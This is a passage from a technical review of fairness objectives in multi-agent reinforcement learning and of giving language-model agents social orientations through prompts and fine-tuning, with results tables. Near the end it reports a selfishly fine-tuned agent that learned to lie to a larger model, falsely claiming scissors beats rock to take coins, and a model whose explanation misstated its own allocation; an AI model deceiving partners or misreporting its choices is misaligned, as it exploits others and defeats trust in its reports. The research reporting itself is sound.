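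The choice of objective depends on whether an agent can make up its losses from one episode in another. Suppose agents accumulate rewards over many episodes and the designer compares the expected minimum of their totals. After ten episodes, choosing between (10, 0) and (0, 10) with equal probability each time gives 37.7, while a steady (4, 4) gives 40. From the sixteenth episode on, the random choice gives more, starting at 64.3 to 64. If the agents take strict turns instead, they already do better than the steady payoff after two episodes. In Cleanup, having the same two agents clean for a whole episode could therefore be fair if the group stays together and rotates the job between episodes, but not if the agents meet only once.

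A designer can also combine both kinds of fairness. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) describes work on dividing goods that combines an exact guarantee on expected outcomes with a weaker guarantee for every realised outcome. In the example, such a rule might require equal expected returns and a minimum return for each agent in every episode.

The product and the geometric mean can also rank policies differently when welfare is averaged over random outcomes. For example, one policy might always give two agents 4 each, while another gives them either 6 each or 1 each with equal probability. The second policy has the higher expected product (18.5 against 16), but the first has the higher expected geometric mean (4 against 3.5). A designer who optimises expected Nash welfare therefore has to specify which form to use.

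### What fair objectives cost to compute

Mandal and Gan study a single learner that chooses actions for n agents with different rewards, and they compute welfare from the agents' expected returns. If the learner knows how the environment works, all the objectives are tractable. The learner solves for the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each step. Every agent's expected return is linear in these probabilities, so maximising the sum or the minimum of the returns is a linear program. For Nash welfare, the learner maximises the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which is a concave problem, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

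Maximizing the Gini function takes a linear program with one constraint for every possible ordering of the agents, so there are 120 constraints for five agents and about 3.6 million for ten. For any candidate solution, the solver can sort the agents by return and check only the constraint most likely to fail, instead of checking them all.

If each agent chooses its own action, however, the program needs a variable for every combination of actions in each state at each step. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, as it does when a single controller chooses actions for a team.

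A learner that doesn't know the environment has to explore it and loses welfare meanwhile. Mandal and Gan bound this loss, called regret, which is the total gap between the best policy's welfare and the learner's over T episodes. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm's regret is at most

minimum or Gini: H²·S·√(AT)

Nash welfare: n·Hⁿ⁺¹·S·√(AT)

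They also prove that the regret for Nash welfare must grow exponentially with the number of agents, whatever the algorithm. Much of this growth comes from the units, so it is a weaker reason to avoid Nash welfare than it first appears. Each agent can earn up to H, so the product can reach Hⁿ, while the minimum can reach only H. Dividing each bound by the largest possible score leaves H·S·√(AT) for the other two objectives and n times that for Nash welfare.

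Expected welfare is much harder to optimise. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy within a certain constant factor of the highest expected Nash welfare, even in an environment with no randomness. In their proof, items appear one at a time and the policy gives each one to an agent. Finding the best policy then means finding the best way to allocate indivisible items, which is known to be hard.

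Welfare of expected returns avoids this difficulty because the policy can use lotteries. With one item and two agents, a coin toss gives each agent half an item on average, which counts as a fair split. Under expected welfare, the Nash welfare is always zero because one agent gets nothing in every episode. Maximizing the expected minimum is also hard, since dividing items of different values evenly between two agents already is. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from requiring fairness in every episode, and much less from the choice of Nash welfare.

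Maximizing expected welfare also requires a policy that remembers who has received what. In an example from Fan and colleagues, the environment first gives a reward of 1 to one of n agents at random. The policy must then choose one agent to leave out while all the others receive 1. A policy that remembers who got the first reward leaves out that agent, so everyone ends up with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. A policy that sees only the current state has to guess, and a wrong guess leaves one agent with 0, which makes Nash welfare 0. Its expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/n, or 0.2 for five agents. Training methods for these objectives have to provide this memory.

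### When designers choose different objectives

Different designers may make different reasonable choices. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, show that this can leave everyone worse off, using a game in which two players receive something only if they choose the same action:

| Player 1 / player 2 | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
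| S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The sum of the players' returns is highest when both choose B, and the lower of the two returns is highest when both choose S. A shared coin toss to decide between these outcomes gives expected returns of 3 and 1.5, which maximises Nash welfare. All three options are defensible, and neither player gains by being the only one to deviate from any of them.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a companion draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, tests how separately trained agents play together in a repeated version of this game. The agents used a form of tit-for-tat that learns to cooperate according to a given welfare function. The table shows average payoffs over 40 training runs.

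| Objectives of the two agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the sum | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both maximise the sum minus a penalty for inequality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Neither agent in the mixed pairs was selfish, but one kept choosing B and the other kept choosing S, so neither ever earned anything. Leaving the welfare function unstated did not solve the problem either. Agents trained with LOLA, a method in which each learner accounts for its effect on the other's learning, averaged 2.69 and 1.34 with the partners they had trained with, but only 1.30 and 0.70 with partners from other runs.

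Mismatched objectives don't always cause failure. In a grid game where players collect coins, one pair with different objectives scored 0.12 on a scale where 1 is the best outcome under either objective, but the score was 0.92 with the objectives swapped between players. The game also created a new problem, because agents sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

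The 2021 paper's remedy is an agent that accepts several welfare functions and switches when its partner seems to be following another one. In the experiments, coordination failed only when the two agents had no acceptable welfare function in common. But a flexible agent is open to exploitation. The draft gives the payoffs when each player can either insist on its preferred objective or accept both:

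| Player 1 / player 2 | Insists on equality | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Insists on the sum | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken, so making the agents flexible only moves the conflict from choosing an action to choosing how flexible to be.

Designers can avoid this by agreeing on a welfare function before they train their agents. Even without an agreement, they can use welfare functions to rule out some demands. If the possible outcomes are (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial and efficient function prefers (1, 11), so a player that insists on it can't claim to be fair.

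Stastny and colleagues argue that symmetric games pose no such problem if the players can use a shared coin toss, because the toss is then optimal under every impartial welfare function. This holds only if welfare is computed from expected returns. In the original game of Chicken, a coin toss over who gives way gives each player 3.5 on average, more than the 3 each from mutual cooperation. But in each round the player who gives way receives only 2, so the expected minimum is 2, compared with 3 under mutual cooperation. Two designers who both want to maximise the minimum can therefore train incompatible agents if one averages the returns before taking the minimum and the other takes the minimum in each round and then averages.

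## Training agents on a fair group objective

Most reinforcement learning algorithms value an action as the reward it brings now plus the return expected afterwards, a rule known as the Bellman principle. The rule works for a team reward, because the total of all agents' returns is still a sum over time steps. It fails when the objective is the minimum return, Nash welfare or the generalised Gini function, because an agent's past rewards affect how much its next reward adds to group welfare.

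### Why the past starts to matter

In an example from Siddique and colleagues' paper on inference-time alignment, a program serves two users and has one last point to hand out. The table shows the final returns and their Gini score, which weights the lower return by 2/3 and the higher one by 1/3.

| Returns so far | Point goes to the first user | Point goes to the second user |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | (11, 2), score 5.00 | (10, 3), score 5.33 |
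| (2, 10) | (3, 10), score 5.33 | (2, 11), score 5.00 |

The current state is the same in both rows but the best action differs, so a policy that takes only the state as input can't pick the best action in both.

A plan that was best at the start can also look wrong halfway through. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives the example of a learner that has earned 10 for one user and nothing for the other, and can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). The Gini weights are 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the better-off one. On future rewards alone, (5, 5) scores 5 and (0, 10) scores 2. Over the whole episode, (0, 10) is better, scoring 10 against 7, because it leaves both users with 10. Algorithms that value each state by its future rewards therefore choose the wrong action.

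How much a policy has to remember depends on whether the designer applies the welfare function to expected returns or to each episode. For expected returns, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer prove in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that a policy needs only the current state if it can choose its actions at random. Expected returns depend only on how often the policy takes each action in each state, and random choices can reproduce any frequencies that a policy with a memory could achieve. If the designer applies the welfare function to each episode, the policy needs a memory, as the example from Fan and colleagues showed.

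Given the 2020 result, a policy with a memory can't beat the best randomized policy when welfare is computed from expected returns, though a memory may make a good policy easier to learn. The 2026 paper by Siddique and colleagues seems to contradict this, since it computes welfare that way and claims that policies with a memory are fairer, but its proof shows only that they are at least as good.

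### One learner serving several users

The 2020 paper deals with a single program whose decisions affect several users, such as a traffic-light controller. Its main method adapts the policy gradient to the generalised Gini function:

1. Estimate each user's expected return from the start of an episode.
2. Sort the users from worst off to best off, and give the worst-off user the largest weight.
3. Calculate how a small change in the policy would affect each user's return.
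4. Add up these effects using the weights, and move the policy in the direction that raises the weighted sum.
5. Repeat, sorting the users again each time.

If J₍₁₎ is the lowest return, J₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on, the direction of the update is

w₁∇J₍₁₎ + w₂∇J₍₂₎ + … + wₙ∇J₍ₙ₎

If one user's return later rises above that of the next user in the order, the two swap weights.

Siddique and colleagues tested this method in three simulated tasks. The first was to protect sea otters and the abalone they eat, with each species as a user. The second was to control the lights at an intersection of four roads, and the third was to share bandwidth among 16 computers. They compared standard algorithms with versions adapted to the Gini function, in 50 runs of the first two tasks and 20 of the third.

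The adapted versions had higher Gini scores in all three tasks and a lower coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the users' returns divided by their mean (0 means everyone got the same). In exchange, the combined density of the two species was lower and average waits at the intersection were longer, though the researchers describe the loss at the intersection as limited.

They also adapted DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. This version did well in the species task but worse than the policy-gradient versions in the intersection task. It can't learn a policy that randomises between actions, and it optimises expected welfare instead of the welfare of expected returns.

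### Changing the objective after training

The 2020 method requires the designer to fix the Gini weights before training. The method in the 2026 paper on Pareto-optimal policies instead trains one network for many sets of weights. During training, the network receives randomly drawn weights along with the state, so a user can enter different weights later. One version of the network receives only the weights and the state, another also receives the rewards earned so far, and a third adds random action choices.

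Siddique and colleagues compared these versions with three algorithms that learn a range of trade-offs without aiming for fairness. The tasks were the species problem, collecting resources on a small grid, and choosing which of seven products to advertise. The fair versions had the highest Gini scores on all three tasks.

To measure how much fairness reduced performance, the researchers used hypervolume, which grows as a set of policies reaches better combinations of returns. The simplest fair version replaces the weighted sum in the baseline algorithm, Envelope, with the Gini function. Its hypervolume was 1% to 6% lower than Envelope's, a difference well within the variation between runs. The version with both a memory and random choices had a higher hypervolume than Envelope in all three tasks. All three fair versions work only when the learner chooses from a limited set of actions.

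The inference-time method by Siddique and colleagues leaves an existing policy unchanged and adds a small network, called QFair, that steers it:

1. Run the frozen policy with a few random actions mixed in, and record every user's rewards.
2. Label each step with the returns so far and with the amount by which that step raised the Gini score.
3. Train QFair to predict the total rise in the Gini score that will follow each action.
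4. During use, make actions with a high prediction more likely and the others less likely.

Step 2 restores the property that ordinary training needs, which is that the rewards over an episode add up to the final score. If the returns go from (10, 2) to (10, 3), the score rises from 4.67 to 5.33, so the reward for that step is 0.67. QFair therefore learns to raise expected welfare, although its designers argue that the right goal is the welfare of expected returns. For the Gini function, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected returns, so QFair in effect raises a lower bound on their goal.

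Their largest published comparison uses a task in which one agent harvests four crops that regrow at different speeds, and each crop counts as a user.

| Method | Total | Worst-off crop | Best-off crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| PPO with QFair | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| PPO trained on the Gini function | 483 | 52 | 203 |
| A2C | 600 | 0.01 | 600 |
| A2C with QFair | 695 | 0.02 | 625 |
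| A2C trained on the Gini function | 614 | 0.00 | 613 |

QFair raised PPO's total by 15%, but the worst-off crop still got almost nothing. The paper describes the results as both fair and efficient, which is hard to accept when the agent still gets 90% of its reward from one crop. The higher total also suggests that PPO had not learned to maximise the total. Training PPO on the Gini function did help the worst-off crop, but it lowered the total by 31%. The same change did not help A2C, so a designer can't assume that training on a fair objective will produce a fair policy.

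### Several agents that choose their own actions

When each agent has its own policy, fair training also has to solve the credit assignment problem. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, find that maximising a team reward alone can lead to unfair outcomes for individual members. They make the team's joint policy equivariant, so if two agents swap situations, they also swap actions. A softer version, which rewards this symmetry without requiring it, achieved more for the team than the strict one and was still fairer than ordinary training. How much the team gave up for fairness depended on how skilled its agents were.

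Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent its own share of the fairness objective. In their method, called FEN, an agent keeps track of u, its average reward per step so far, and m, the group's mean of these averages. It then learns from

(m/c) / (ε + |u/m − 1|)

where c is the largest reward an agent can get in one step and ε is 0.1. The top of the fraction rises when the group uses its resources well. The bottom rises when the agent is either above or below the group's mean.

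Suppose four agents share one resource that gives a reward of 1 per step to whichever agent occupies it, and the group's mean reward is 0.24 per step. If all four agents average 0.24, each gets a fair-efficient reward of 2.4. If one agent instead averages 0.88 while the group's mean stays the same, that agent's fair-efficient reward is 0.09.

It is hard to train a single policy on this signal, because the best action in a given state changes with the other agents' earnings. FEN therefore gives each agent a controller and four sub-policies. The controller learns from the fair-efficient reward and picks the next sub-policy to act every 25 or 50 steps. The first sub-policy learns to maximise the agent's extrinsic reward, and the other three learn behaviours that the controller can tell apart. After training, an agent that was behind the group usually used the first sub-policy, and one that was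 ahead switched to the others. In one task, those others had learned to keep away from the rewards.

Jiang and Lu tested FEN with four agents sharing one resource, and with ten agents that grew bigger and faster with each ghost they ate. They call the second task the Matthew effect, because the rich get richer.

| Method | Shared resource: share of time in use | Coefficient of variation | Worst-off agent | Matthew effect: ghosts eaten | Coefficient of variation | Worst-off agent |
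|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 791 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Team average | 84% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 527 | 0.86 | 2 |
| Minimum | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 18 | 2.04 | 0 |
| FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 830 | 0.06 | 79 |
| FEN with a single policy | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 251 | 0.06 | 23 |

Fairness lowered use of the shared resource by six percentage points. In the Matthew effect task it did not lower the total eaten, since ten medium-sized agents ate more than a few giants. Agents trained on the worst-off agent's score learned almost nothing in this task, probably because that score stayed near zero whatever the others did.

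In a third task, five agents collected gems to make five different parts. Each finished product needed one of every part, so an equal outcome was also the efficient one. Each product took 12 gems, so the 700 gems available were enough for 58 products. FEN agents made 48, selfish agents 19 and team-average agents only 9.

These comparisons probably overstate FEN's advantage somewhat. The team-average agents learned independently, without value decomposition or any other help with credit assignment, and the inequity-averse agents used settings from earlier work.

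Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also build on an agent's own reward. Each agent's network has a self-oriented policy and a team-oriented one. The agent first learns to increase its own reward, then to reach a fair solution for the group. OpenAI Five followed a similar order, with a "team spirit" parameter that was raised during training. Zimmer and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in several tasks and found that each part of their design helped.

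### Making selfish agents act fairly

The methods above assume that every agent accepts the fair objective. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the agents stay selfish and change who gets to lead. In their games a leader moves first, and the others respond with whatever pays them best at that moment. These are the two-player payoffs, with the leader's listed first:

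| Game | Leader's selfish choice | Leader's fair choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, −2 | 2, 1 |
| Chicken | 7, 2 | 6, 6 |
| Resource collection | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |

Agents that take turns as leader earn more if they also make the fair choice. Over the four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish agents that alternate as leader earn 2 each, while two that alternate and make the fair choice earn 6 each.

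Dodwadmath and Maghsudi add a mediator, a separate learner that picks the leader each round to raise the lowest return. It tracks what every agent has earned, so it can pass over an agent that led selfishly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish choice gains the leader 1 point, but the leader then loses at least 1 point in every later round that it would otherwise have led. The prospect of being passed over can't deter a selfish choice in the last round, so the mediator can also move reward between agents at the end of the episode. Without these transfers, agents learned to lead fairly in every round except the last.

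The researchers compared the full mediator with a fixed leader, alternating leaders, a vote, and mediators that lacked the transfers or the record of past earnings. The full mediator reached the best possible minimum return in Chicken and came close in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also did best in the harder version of resource collection, where every agent had a selfish option. In the easier two-player version, the simpler mediators also reached the best result.

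This study can't show how much total payoff a pair loses by choosing fairly, because the fair choice also gives the pair a larger total in all three games (3 instead of 1, 12 instead of 9, and 8 instead of 6). A harder test would use a game in which the equal outcome has the smaller total, such as Chicken with the payoffs given earlier (3 each if both players give way, but 5 and 2 if only one does).

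### What each method requires

| Method | Who is in control | Whose rewards it needs | Would a selfish agent follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini policy gradient | One learner makes every decision | Every user's, in training | Doesn't apply, since users take no actions |
| QFair | One learner makes every decision | Every user's, in training and in use | Doesn't apply, for the same reason |
| FEN | Each agent trains itself | Every agent's average, or estimates passed between neighbours | No |
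| Mediator | Each agent trains itself, but a trusted mediator picks the leader | Every agent's, seen only by the mediator | Yes, under certain conditions |

In FEN, agents can estimate the group's mean without a central computer. Each agent keeps its own estimate and repeatedly moves it towards its neighbours' estimates. In the Matthew effect scenario, agents using this method ate 841 ghosts, about the same as the 830 eaten with the exact mean.

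Jiang and Lu prove that FEN leads to equal shares if every agent maximises the fair-efficient reward, but they didn't test it against an agent that doesn't. In the shared-resource task, such an agent could stay on the resource for the whole episode and earn almost 1 per step, while FEN agents average about 0.23. Two agents can't occupy the same square, so the others couldn't remove it. A selfish agent could also underreport its earnings, which would lower its neighbours' estimates of the mean and make them take less.

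Dodwadmath and Maghsudi prove that, with the mediator, no agent gains by deviating from the fair outcome. The proof assumes that the agents know the rules of the game, that leading gives a higher reward than following, and that each agent has a single best way to keep being chosen. The mediator also needs honest information about rewards and the power to enforce transfers.

### What to report

A fair objective can look successful on one measure and fail on another, so researchers should publish at least four results for each method:

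- **Every agent's extrinsic return.** Readers can then calculate whichever welfare function they prefer. Results for single episodes should accompany the averages, because a group can be equal on average and unequal every time.
- **The total**, next to the totals of selfish agents and of agents with a team reward. In the Matthew effect, FEN with a single policy was as equal as full FEN but ate less than a third as many ghosts.
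- **The worst-off agent's return.** QFair reduced the spread in the crop task while the worst-off crop stayed near zero.
- **A measure of spread, with its formula.** In the crop task, the published coefficient of variation for PPO is 0.9997. By the formula that Jiang and Lu use, it would be about 2, since one of four crops got nearly everything. The two papers' figures are therefore not comparable.

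## Giving language-model agents a social orientation

The agents in the earlier experiments began training with no habits, so their concern for others had to come from the reward. A language model has already learned to predict the next word in a vast body of human writing, which is full of generous and selfish people. A designer can draw on this without changing the model by describing an orientation in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The designer can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on an effective reward or on examples of the desired choices.

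Either way, the designer has to check that the orientation affects the model's choices, because a model can describe an altruist well and still keep most of the points. The choices should shift with the orientation, stay the same when only the wording or the order of the options changes, and reflect the same orientation in other games.

### Prompting models with human Slider answers

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tests prompting with the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns over a pot that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. On each turn, a player can either pass or stop the game and take 75% of the pot, leaving 25% for the other. If nobody stops in six turns, each player gets nothing in the "zero-end" version and 140 points in the "fair-end" version.

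Selfish players should stop on the first turn. On the last turn, stopping gives the player 180, more than either ending would. The player who moves before that expects this, and so does better by stopping on the fifth turn. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first, where stopping gives the players 30 and 10.

Concern for the partner changes this. Suppose a player expects the partner to stop on the next turn. By passing on the first turn, the player loses 10 points and the partner gains 50, so passing is worthwhile at a reward angle above 11°. On the fifth turn, the player loses 90 and the partner gains 130, so the angle must be above 35°. Stopping should therefore become more common as the game goes on and less common as concern rises. The last turn of the zero-end game is an exception, because passing there hurts both players.

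The researchers compared eight models with people who had played the same games, 164 in the zero-end version and 162 in the fair-end one. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, Google's Gemma-4-31B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. All answered without reasoning first, so the results may not hold for models that reason before they choose.

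With no orientation in the prompt, the models differed widely. GPT-5.1 passed on every turn of the fair-end game, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, stopped from the third turn on. Three of the smaller models stopped almost every time. People played differently in the two versions of the game, but most models played almost the same way in both.

The researchers then gave each model a real participant's six Slider choices, score and category, and told it to act accordingly. They repeated this for all 56 patterns of answers in the human sample and weighted the results by how common each pattern was. They measured error as the average gap, over the six turns, between the model's probability of stopping and the rate at which humans stopped. Giving the models an orientation reduced this error by an average of 25% in the zero-end game (from 0.32 to 0.24) and 36% in the fair-end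 game (from 0.46 to 0.28).

These gains look smaller when compared with random play. In the zero-end game, only two of the eight models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini, matched people better than an agent that tossed a coin on every turn, even after the models had received the human profiles. In the fair-end game, five did. The measure favours random play, since a stopping rate of 50% can never be more than 0.5 away from the human rate, while a model that always stops can be off by nearly 1. Averaging over 56 profiles also pulls a model's rates towards the middle, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of profiles alone. A control with profiles unrelated to generosity would show how much.

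A model can match people well without understanding the game. GPT-5.4 Mini matched people most closely in the fair-end game, with an error of about 0.1, but it was one of three models with less than a 23% chance of passing the comprehension test given to the human participants.

The link between the score in a model's instructions and its behaviour is better evidence that the models used the profiles. The table applies the published statistical fit, which pools all eight models, to two common human scores, 8° (individualistic) and 37° (prosocial).

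| Turn | Zero-end: stops at 8° | Zero-end: stops at 37° | Fair-end: stops at 8° | Fair-end: stops at 37° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 85% | 76% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

A higher score made stopping less likely on every turn except the last turn of the zero-end game, which is how a player who cares about the partner should behave.

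### Following an instruction or having a preference

Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the Slider with no orientation in the prompt, and the scores changed with details that shouldn't matter. Listing the same nine options of each item in reverse order lowered the average score. Asking a model to predict a participant's choice, instead of making its own, tended to raise the score, and with the standard order it moved GPT-5.4 from selfish to prosocial. The scores also had no detectable relation to how the models played the Centipede Game by default.

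A model with a stable preference should get roughly the same score however the options are listed, and the preference should affect its choices in a game without a reminder. To follow an instruction, a model needs only information about how someone with given Slider answers tends to behave, and the models evidently had some. That is enough for simulating people. But when an agent acts on someone's behalf, its orientation then depends on the prompt, and whoever can change the prompt can probably change the orientation.

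Evidence on other questionnaires is mixed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews studies in which models' answers shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the answer options. It also describes work by Mazeika and colleagues, who asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes and found that the choices fitted a coherent ranking, more so in larger models. Both findings can be true because Mazeika and colleagues treated leftover inconsistencies as random variation, so a ranking can fit well on average while single answers still depend on presentation.

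A more demanding test is whether measured preferences predict what a model does in other settings. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 personas and observed them on 15 standard preference tests and in three social dilemmas. From the models' choices, they estimated how much weight a model put on its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also estimated how it made decisions, such as whether it planned only one round ahead and how often it repeated its last move. Without these estimates of decision-making, a model that plans badly could look selfish.

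Preferences estimated from the standard tests didn't consistently predict play in the dilemmas, but a behavioural model fitted to one dilemma could somewhat predict play in the others. The personas broadly had the intended effect, though it varied between models and games. The team overlaps with Saponara's, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Still, a designer would do better to check an agent's orientation in a game that resembles its real task than to rely on the Slider.

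Agents also tend to follow instructions less when doing so lowers their own payoff. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game with an explicit moral context, and they often failed to act in line with it, particularly when that meant a lower payoff for themselves.

### An early use of the Slider, in 2023

Three years earlier, *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the Slider to test whether models could adopt an orientation at all. The eight models included GPT-4, an early Claude from Anthropic and several small open models. Each had to describe a person with altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive values, pretend to be that person, state a goal for the task and then answer the six items.

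GPT-4 did best and Claude second. Nearly all the models did well as prosocial characters and worse as altruists or competitors, which the researchers attribute to the extra reasoning and planning those roles need. The scoring could produce much of this pattern by itself. A model received 60 minus the distance between its Slider angle and a target angle. A respondent who ignores the instruction and leaves every slider in the middle scores about 23°, which earns the following marks:

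| Instructed value | Target angle | Mark for leaving every slider in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 45° | 38 |
| Individualistic | 0° | 37 |
| Altruistic | 57.15° | 26 |
| Competitive | −12.04° | 25 |

The models did worst on the two values whose targets lie furthest from an indifferent answer. Comparing each model's angle with its angle with no instruction would have separated the effect of the role from the effect of the scale.

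The published example of an altruistic conversation shows that a stated goal is weak evidence. On the item that always pays the respondent 85, the model could have given the other person 85 too. It gave 50, but its explanation reversed the two amounts, with 85 for the other person and 50 for itself.

### Fine-tuning on moral rewards

Fine-tuning is the closer equivalent of the reward formulas used for ordinary learning agents. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied to a language model two of the moral rewards that they had earlier given to simple learners. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt never named the game. It showed the payoffs and the previous round, and called the two moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't simply recall what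 it had read about the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model received one of four rewards:

- the game payoff alone
- a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise 0 (the "deontological" or rule-based reward)
- the sum of both players' payoffs (the "utilitarian" reward)
- the game payoff minus the same penalty

Training lasted 1,000 episodes, with five runs for each reward. In the main experiments the opponent played tit-for-tat. Models trained on the game payoff learned to defect. The utilitarian models learned to cooperate. The rule-based models almost never defected against a cooperator, and they also learned to cooperate in general, although their reward didn't require it.

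Constant cooperation earns more against tit-for-tat than constant defection does, so the selfish result isn't the best selfish play. The model probably learned mostly from each round's immediate payoff, in which defecting always gains 1 point.

By the same arithmetic, the combined reward favours tit-for-tat. After a partner has cooperated, defecting gains 1 but incurs a penalty of 3, so the model should cooperate. After a partner has defected, there is no penalty, so the model should defect. This gives agents a reason to protect themselves from defectors, which the norm-following agents in the earlier population experiment lacked. In training, models trained on the combined reward cooperated and defected about equally often across the runs and learned to avoid defecting against cooperators.

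Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the game payoff and then on a moral reward, for 500 episodes each. The second phase reduced the models' selfish play, and in later tests they behaved much like models trained only on the moral reward. This method can therefore change an existing selfish habit, at least in a game this simple.

To test whether the models had learned a value or just a habit, the researchers had them play the Stag Hunt, Chicken and two other coordination games against an opponent that moved at random. Models trained on the rule followed it in nearly every game. The utilitarian models cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, even in a game where the pair earns most by defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, always cooperating also maximises the total payoff, so training on it could not teach the models the difference.

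The models' habits were also partly tied to the labels used in training. The models behaved as before when the moves were given new names, but their behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the two trained labels. They also tended to choose between those labels in a similar way in unrelated prompts without payoffs, particularly when the prompt mentioned a game. These results suggest that designers should train on several games whose best actions differ, and shuffle the labels throughout.

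*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes OpenAI's GPT-4o to copy calculated choices instead of training it with a reward. These are the best choices for a selfish player and for a moral player in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first. The moral player, *homo moralis*, has the preference that Alger and Weibull showed selection can favour, which gives some weight to what would happen if the partner acted the same way. This method needs no trial and error, but the designer must specify what the player believes about its partner and work out the right answers in advance.

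*MoralReason* (2025) uses written moral dilemmas instead of matrix games. On dilemmas unlike those in training, a model rewarded for rule-based reasoning scored 0.657 for that kind of reasoning, an increase of 0.45. Training for utilitarian reasoning also worked, but training for virtue ethics did not work well.

### Training on one's own reward, or on everyone's

Fine-tuning can also remove concern for others that a model already has. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player dilemmas, each only on its own reward and without telling any of them to exploit others. Every family became greedy in every game, including models that had started out fairly cooperative.

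The most complex of the three games was Trust-and-Split. In each round, both players get a private rock, paper or scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message and then states how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims. The pair scores the most points in total when the player with the losing hand claims nothing. The table shows average points per round for agents built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

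| Training | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training on the sum of both players' rewards almost reached the maximum of 50 when the partner cooperated, but a greedy partner took nearly three times as much as the cooperator. A smaller weight α on the partner's reward wouldn't have solved this. If the partner claims everything, a player with the losing hand who claims nothing instead of everything gives up 5 points and gives the partner 50. That is worthwhile for any α above about 0.09 (training on the sum is equivalent to α = 0.5), whether the partner is generous or greedy in other rounds.

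Advantage Alignment makes an agent's concern for its partner depend on experience. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much better it turns out than expected. Ordinary training strengthens actions that have a positive advantage for the agent itself. This method adds a second term, the partner's advantage multiplied by a running total of the agent's own recent advantages. The total acts as a prosociality weight that can grow, shrink or turn negative, so the agent learns to help its partner when its own recent results have been better than expected and to harm it when they have been worse. Without this term, the agents were greedy in every run.

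The researchers then trained selfish newcomers against frozen agents. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the newcomer learned to cooperate, because that earned it the most. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning, the newcomer learned to cheat. When it held scissors and the larger model held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it deserved the coins, and the larger model accepted this.

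Prompting a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games, where it is harder to tell what counts as defection. Advantage Alignment wasn't reliable either. Two of the eight runs turned greedy, and the same settings failed in all three runs on another model, Olmo3 7B. The method also needs the partner's rewards during training, though not afterwards.

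### Mixing values in a community

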